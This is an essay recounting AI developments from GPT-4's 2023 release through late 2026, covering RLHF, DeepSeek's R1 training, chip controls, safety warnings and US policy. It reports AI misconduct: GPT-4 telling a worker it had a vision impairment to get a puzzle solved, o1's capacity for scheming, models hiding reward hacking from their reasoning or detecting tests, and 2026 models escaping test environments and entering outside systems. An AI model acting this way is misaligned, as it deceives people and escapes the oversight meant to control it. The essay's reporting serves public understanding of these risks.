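OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, the same day that Anthropic offered Claude to customers. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10 percent. A later analysis put GPT-4 lower, arguing that the comparison group included too many people who had failed the exam before. OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, so the scaling law was still reliable.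 The company withheld the model's size, data and training compute, citing competition and safety.

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI, test whether the model could copy itself and gather money and computers without help. The center found it could not. In one test, though, the model contacted a worker to solve a visual puzzle that websites use to block programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. Eight days after GPT-4 came out, an open letter asked laboratories to pause training anything more powerful.

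### Did RLHF make AI safer or only easier to sell?

RLHF made the models of 2022 safer in ordinary use. InstructGPT made up fewer facts than GPT-3, and when asked to be respectful it wrote about 25 percent less toxic text, though it was no less biased. ChatGPT refused many harmful requests that InstructGPT would have carried out. But RLHF trains a model to give answers that people approve of, and people can't always tell whether an answer is good. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives a small example of the method's drawbacks. Before RLHF, the model's stated probabilities matched how often it was right, but afterwards the match was worse.

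*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* notes that Christiano, who never presented RLHF as a complete solution, described it as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems. One of these is how to judge a machine's work when the machine knows more than the judge. Ouyang and colleagues likewise acknowledged that their work did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

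People who shared Christiano's fears argued that RLHF had sped up the commercial race. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made this argument in early 2023 in the comments on Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka thought that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's effect was equal to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that somebody would have used RLHF sooner or later, and that training on well-written conversations alone would have worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT caused a shock because it was free and easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

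Ouyang and colleagues had measured the gap that Christiano and Habryka were arguing about. The contractors preferred the full method's answers to those of a model trained only on written examples about 73 percent of the time. That is more than one would expect from Christiano's argument, but training on written examples had already greatly improved on GPT-3. Habryka later offered Sydney as evidence of what happens to a chatbot without RLHF, but he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. He was wrong that little else had changed since GPT-3, because the underlying model had also improved a good deal.

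Christiano was surely right that the method would have spread. It pleased customers more than making the model a hundred times larger did, for 2 percent of the computation, so developers had reason to use it even without a safety argument. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an early comment on the InstructGPT paper, pointed out that people interested only in capabilities should pay attention too. DeepMind had also trained a chatbot, Sparrow, with human feedback before ChatGPT appeared, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Sparrow is weaker evidence of the method spreading than it looks, because DeepMind had helped invent the method in 2017.

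Christiano's and Habryka's final estimates were not very far apart. Christiano guessed that very advanced AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, and Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka worried more about how many companies would now join in, particularly Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the laboratories that had led the field until then.

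## Reasoning models, DeepSeek and the spending on data centres, 2024–2026

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Earlier chatbots could already do a little of this, and they solved more problems if the user added "Let's think step by step", because each step became part of the text from which they predicted the next. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, to break hard steps into easier ones and to try another approach when the first one failed.

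The gain was largest in subjects such as mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem exam for the best American high school students, the older GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems and o1 solved 74 percent. Using more computation to answer raised o1's score further. It reached 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, and 93 percent when a separate scoring program ranked 1,000 answers.

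Laboratories now had a second way to improve results by spending more money. The scaling law of 2020 covered pretraining, which a company pays for once per model, but long reasoning costs money every time a customer asks a question. OpenAI published charts showing that o1's accuracy rose steadily as the company multiplied the computation used in training and in answering questions, but it did not explain how the training worked.

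### How DeepSeek trained R1

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and explained how it had trained the model. DeepSeek is a laboratory in Hangzhou that the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023. R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics, and anyone could download its weights.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. To train the first, R1-Zero, the team took a model that had only been pretrained, gave it problems with checkable answers and told it to reason before answering. A program compared each mathematical answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code against tests. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. For these problems the team avoided learned reward models like InstructGPT's, which a model under training can exploit. It also left out mathematical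 proofs, which a program could not reliably check.

The training method, group relative policy optimization, compares a model's answers to the same question with one another. Each answer has an advantage,

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where r is the answer's own reward. Suppose the model answers a question four times and only one answer is right, so that the rewards for accuracy are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √[(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4] = 0.433.

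- The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73.
- Each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

The training program then makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing, so it needs problems that it solves only some of the time. DeepSeek used groups of 16. A single right answer among 16 has an advantage of 3.87, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one.

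The method that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT needs a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict partway through an answer how good the finished answer will be. This is hard to predict when the model may reverse its reasoning a thousand words later. DeepSeek instead used the average score of a group of answers to the same question, which saved the computation that the second network would have needed. In a test on a smaller model, the older method came close to matching the new one, but only after careful tuning.

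R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 rounds. In each round the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, which made about 5.3 million answers in all. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and to 86.7 percent when the team took the most common of 16 answers. The training did not reward length, but the reasoning grew to thousands of tokens. At one point the model suddenly began to write "wait" much more often before going back over a step.

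R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and wrote poorly. DeepSeek trained the final R1 on examples of readable reasoning and about 800,000 further examples, and added a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 53.3 |
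| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

Almost all of the mathematical ability came from the simple reward. The model could already produce a good line of reasoning now and then, because its pretraining text was full of mathematics and code and included some web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written. Reinforcement learning made it do so reliably. Guo and colleagues' statement that sophisticated reasoning seemed to emerge "organically" is therefore only partly true.

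### Who may read the reasoning, and whether to trust it

OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning. Its reasons included competitive advantage and safety. A company that can read a model's reasoning might notice a plan to manipulate the user. OpenAI wrote that for this to work, it must not train the reasoning to comply with its policies, or the model might learn to write acceptable reasoning whatever it was about to do. Without that training, some of the reasoning may be unfit to show the public.

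OpenAI published statements from two outside testers on the day it released o1-preview, and *OpenAI o1* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) collected them that same day. METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities in the time it had. Apollo Research, a British safety laboratory, thought the model could do simple scheming, meaning it could pursue a goal while hiding this from people. Apollo had prompted the model to misbehave, so the test showed whether it could scheme, not whether it was inclined to.

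DeepSeek showed users R1's full reasoning. In training, it applied a harmlessness reward to the reasoning as well as the final answer, which OpenAI had warned against and which may have made the reasoning less honest. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for reasoning in one language because people preferred to read it, although this slightly lowered the model's scores.

Research at the American companies soon supported OpenAI's warning. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that when it penalized a model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks, the model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it. Anthropic then put hints in test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 percent of the time and R1 39 percent. That July, about 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published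 a joint paper that called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity and asked developers to preserve it.

Laboratories received this warning better than most earlier ones, largely because their own staff had written it and because readable reasoning also helps engineers find faults. But the paper was not binding, so a company that found a cheaper or more effective way for models to reason without words would have to decide on its own whether to give it up.

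### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

In December 2024 DeepSeek published a training cost of $5.576 million for V3, the model from which it made R1. It calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Newspapers compared this figure with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies were spending.

The number is plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about

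6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This comes to about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip over the 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining. That is about a third of the chip's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which a well-run laboratory can achieve.

But the figure covers only the final training run. It excludes earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek stated, and also salaries and hardware purchases. The 2,048 chips used in the run would have cost about $60 million at $30,000 each. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost $1.6 billion, though this was partly guesswork. DeepSeek later said that the reinforcement learning and other steps that turned V3 into R1 added only $294,000.

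That January, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was roughly in line with the usual yearly fall in costs. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered a better model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei was a competitor, but he was comparing the cost of one final training run with that of another, which newspapers mostly were not doing.

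On January 27, 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the company lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company until then. Investors feared that laboratories would need fewer chips if a good model was so cheap to train. The cost figure had been public for a month, so they were probably reacting to the sudden popularity of DeepSeek's app. R1 was also weak evidence that demand would fall, since a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers uses more chip time for every customer. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

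### Stargate and the borrowed money

The day after DeepSeek released R1, President Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The new company planned to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years, starting with $100 billion. Elon Musk wrote that the partners did not have the money, and they did lack most of it at the time. The plans grew anyway. In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, while the company expected to end the year with annualized revenue of just over $20 billion. Some of the deals were circular. Nvidia, for example, said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would buy Nvidia's chips.

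In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the AI computing capacity added each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, compared with roughly six times in 2023, when companies were rushing to buy chips after ChatGPT. The record for computing power in a single data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024.

At a conference in Berkeley in early August 2026, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called this spending the biggest scientific bet in the history of civilization, larger than the Apollo program or the Manhattan Project, as Bao Yilong (2026) reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Google alone was spending about $200 billion that year. Sekhon said the investment case rested mainly on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself.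 He conceded that AI revenue did not yet support the spending, and that the industry could hit an "air pocket" if the data centers were finished before the income arrived.

In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page projected that in the third quarter the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference.

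In the autumn, investors grew less patient. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent on November 5, to about 12 percent below its October record. Reuters listed worries about financing, about returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centers. By 24/7 Wall St.'s count, an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November. Investors' fears had a better basis than in January 2025, because they concerned debts and income rather than a misread training cost. But falling share prices are weak evidence about whether the technology works, since railways stayed in use after their shares collapsed in the 1840s.

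### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States had been trying since October 2022 to keep this kind of computing power from China. The first rule barred exports of chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which did arithmetic as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly, so it could be sold in China. The Commerce Department extended the rule to cover such chips in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and its engineers worked hard to get around the slow connections.

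The policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 the US government blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it allowed them again. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Chinese officials, who wanted companies to buy domestic chips, discouraged some purchases.

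Throughout this period, Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The chips were in data centers in countries such as Malaysia, and engineers in Beijing used them over the internet. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 was meant to stop this. The Commerce Department's export office, BIS (2026), said the rule would keep companies from evading the existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

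The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the terms. An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, little more than a third of the size of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. Data centers connected to work as one count together, and those that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced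 chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

### The dispute over distillation

Chinese laboratories could also benefit from American computing without using the chips, by training their own models on the answers of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation. In DeepSeek's tests on its own models, a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from R1's answers scored 72.6 percent on AIME, compared with 47 percent for a model of the same size trained directly by reinforcement learning.

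OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. Guo and colleagues replied that they did not deliberately include text generated by OpenAI's models in the last stage of V3's pretraining, and that the answers in their data came from ordinary web pages. This denial covers only pretraining. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

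On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models, and using thousands of false accounts is hard to call standard practice. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one reason among several.

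### Did the controls slow Chinese laboratories?

The best evidence that they did comes from the Chinese companies. Liang said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. In November 2026 unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas chips.

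People who doubt that export controls work usually cite R1, which appeared only four months after o1. But DeepSeek had trained it on chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule, so R1 shows that this rule was weak and is little evidence about a strict one. It is also quicker to match a result that somebody else has shown to be possible than to achieve it first. Smuggling weakened the later rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department described one network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's best chips.

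The controls probably slowed Chinese laboratories somewhat by limiting how many experiments they could run and how many customers they could serve, but the laboratories still followed a few months behind. The controls also gave DeepSeek a strong reason to economize, and it published its methods for everyone to use. The 2026 rule may have a larger effect if the government enforces it, because renting had been the easiest way around the other controls.

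### AI's part in AI research

Sekhon's investment case depends on AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

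These findings are compatible, because faster coding speeds up only part of a project. If coding takes 40 percent of a project's time, and choosing experiments and waiting for chips to run them takes the rest, then making the coding five times faster cuts the total time to 68 percent of the original. The project is then about 47 percent faster. Even instant coding would leave 60 percent of the original time, so the project could not become twice as fast unless AI also shortened the other work.

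Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more enthusiastic in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Things may have changed in seven weeks, but the two statements also used different standards. The article describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which was already happening in October. Sekhon had used the term for a model that redesigns itself without people, and said in August that the technology was far from doing so. Google's interests also differ, because a large speed-up would call for stricter precautions in a safety report but helps to justify $200 billion of spending in an interview.

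The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", moved its forecasts much earlier on November 10. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), every author expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had given this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. The authors now see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

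The group's main evidence is its estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Outsiders cannot measure this well, and Google, with similar tools, had found no significant effect a month earlier. The group has also revised its dates in both directions, and in December 2025 it moved them about three years later. However, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026, as one would expect if AI were contributing a good deal. The forecast is also in line with the views of Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who both said at the Berkeley conference in August that recursive self-improvement could arrive in 2027 or 2028.

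## Public warnings and government responses, 2023–2026

Eight days after GPT-4 appeared, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute had hosted the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and had asked for more research that year. The 2023 letter asked "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include every key developer, and governments were to impose it if the companies didn't agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

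OpenAI had written a month earlier that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of computing power. The Future of Life Institute quoted this passage and added, "That point is now." Fortune (2023) reported that the institute also wanted governments to create AI regulators and make companies liable for harm. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking anyone to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale.

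Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 others eventually signed it too. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter was published. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing data centers.

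No laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Google was training its first Gemini model by May. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. His company may therefore have spent the six months doing roughly what the letter asked, for its own reasons, but nobody outside OpenAI could check.

### Hinton's exit and the extinction statement

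Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public on May 1, 2023. Hinton, who was 75, said that Google had acted responsibly but that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected the company. He no longer believed that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

His main reason was the way neural networks share what they learn. A thousand copies of one network can each study different text and then combine the changes to their weights, so every copy learns from all of it. People can pass on knowledge only by talking and writing, which is much slower. Turing had expected thinking machines to learn by talking too.

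On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of the three leading laboratories, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. The center kept the statement short and left out any commitment to act because many people agreed about the danger but not about how to address it.

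### The critics and the replies

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" had answered the pause letter within days. They objected that its talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers who label data, taking other people's writing and concentrating power in a few hands. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that a society can deal with several risks at once.

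In experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more in any case. The results are good evidence about the public, but they don't settle whether such warnings distract governments, whose time is limited. Before Britain's AI summit in November 2023, more than 100 organizations and individuals had complained to the prime minister that the guest list left out the workers and communities AI already affected.

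In October 2023, Andrew Ng said that some large companies would rather not compete with free, open models, and were spreading the idea that AI could cause human extinction to get laws that would burden their rivals. Altman's request to the US Senate that May for an agency to license the most capable models gave this claim some support. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely, which did not fit a conspiracy of big technology companies. His reply is a fair defense of himself and Bengio, who had nothing to gain, but it doesn't rule out the motive Ng attributed to the companies.

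Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that the systems of 2023 could not plan and barely understood the physical world, that a wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, and that engineers would make AI safe gradually, as they had done with aircraft. But Nick Bostrom's argument does not depend on a wish to dominate, because resources and self-protection are useful for almost any goal. The comparison with aircraft holds only if people survive the early accidents and can learn from them. LeCun's point about planning was stronger in 2023 than it is now, when companies sell agents that work on one project for days.

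### The US order and Bletchley

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, voluntarily promised President Biden that they would have outsiders test their models before release. Biden's executive order of October 30 was partly binding. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their training plans and safety test results to the government if a model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 300 times the figure for GPT-3. No model known at the time had reached that threshold. The order did not empower the government to stop a release. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, describes this approach as already light-touch.

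Two days later, Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which had 28 signatories according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The group at Villa Serbelloni had listed similar dangers in 1972 but did nothing more. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding, but afterwards Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models, and in late 2024 the two jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their safety policies and to say which risks would make them hold a model back.

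### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, tried to turn such promises into law. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and after it failed he wrote a narrower bill, SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, with the fullest duties for companies that have over $500 million in revenue |
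| Safety plan | Write one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release at an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm; a means of shutting the model down | No rule |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Penalty | For harm, up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute at a first violation | Up to $1 million per violation |

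OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, along with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Fei-Fei Li, who had built ImageNet, objected that developers would stop giving away their models if they could be held responsible for what other people did with modified versions. (Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her new company.) Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading laboratories. After winning amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

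The companies' opposition is the best evidence against Ng's theory. A company that wanted the law to crush smaller rivals should have welcomed a bill that exempted every model costing less than $100 million. Perhaps the large companies wanted to write the rules themselves, or perhaps they supported regulation only in principle.

Both houses passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used for anything risky. DeepSeek soon strengthened the first point by training V3, the model behind R1, with about a thirtieth of the compute in the bill's threshold. This is a reason for a wider law, but Newsom did not propose one. He appointed a group of experts, with Li among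 its leaders, to advise him on what to do next.

Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exactly a year after the veto. The law mainly requires disclosure. A company may decide how much risk it accepts, but it must publish its policy, and the state can fine it for breaking that policy. This made the Seoul promises enforceable in California, where most of the leading laboratories are.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an order opposing state AI laws in general. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as protection from the "inconsistent and costly" demands of different states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

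### From safety to opportunity

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, ending the duty to report safety tests. Vice President JD Vance presented the change to other governments three weeks later at a summit in Paris, telling delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the next summit, in New Delhi, that Vance had sought to refocus the conversation in this way (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

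The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris declaration. Britain renamed its testing organization the AI Security Institute, and the United States soon dropped the word "safety" from the name of its own. Both organizations kept testing models, so their work changed less than their governments' rhetoric. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", MeriTalk reported. The European Union was the main exception to this voluntary approach. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, has since August 2025 required developers of the largest models sold there to assess and reduce serious risks.

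The Future of Life Institute responded to the new mood with a stronger demand, publishing a statement on October 22, 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with people who agree on little else, such as Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign. Critics asked how an inspector would recognize work on superintelligence, since the same training run might produce a better office assistant. The signers had no definite answer, and no government adopted the ban.

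### The warnings of September 2026

By summer 2026 the American government was again reviewing new models, but on voluntary terms. In June Trump ordered officials to write a framework for the reviews, and in August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others agreed to it at the White House. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy groups asked Trump to release it because the public could not otherwise know what the companies had agreed to.

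The same summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had got out of their test environments. Anthropic eventually counted four cases in which Claude models had entered other organizations' systems without permission.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that he accused both of failing to act responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He gave up his shares to leave, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), which makes his warning hard to dismiss as salesmanship. He told Axios that models can now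 detect when people are testing them, and called this "just a daily fact" of the work.

Forlini (2026) counted more than 150 million views of the post within two days and complained that it offered no remedy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observed that others had said much the same before. This post may have drawn more attention because readers had spent the summer hearing about AI agents that broke into computers.

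Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science and did not resign, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He considered current models low-risk but put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

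A figure like Hubinger's is a personal judgement that nobody can derive from data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past extinctions by AI to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan is more useful than his figure, since he was in a position to know. Anthropic was making a similar disclosure to investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

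By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. The New York Times had just reported that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

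On October 8 Bengio published an essay titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". This advice contradicts the reasoning of Anthropic's founders, who thought careful people had to work on the most capable models. If all the careful people left, the companies would probably continue with less careful staff. But employees who stay also help build the next model, and the reports they write make it easier to sell. Coxon drew far more attention by leaving than he had as an employee, though Hubinger's admission carried weight because he had not left. Bengio's advice would matter most if so many people followed it that a laboratory could not easily replace them. OpenAI's staff showed this in 2023 when they threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal.

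### The White House accord

Three weeks after Coxon's post, on September 29, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the promises to Biden, did not sign. In an executive order the same day, Trump told federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence."

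Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, including whether they break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
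4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The signers added that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

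Amodei, who signed the pledge, told reporters that it was only "a start". Zuckerberg, another signer, agreed that the companies might do more and said the pledge was meant to give customers confidence, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote as though the companies had now dealt with the matter.

Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that it would include Vance and the treasury secretary. On December 3 the task force met the six companies, and the White House published dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

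| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
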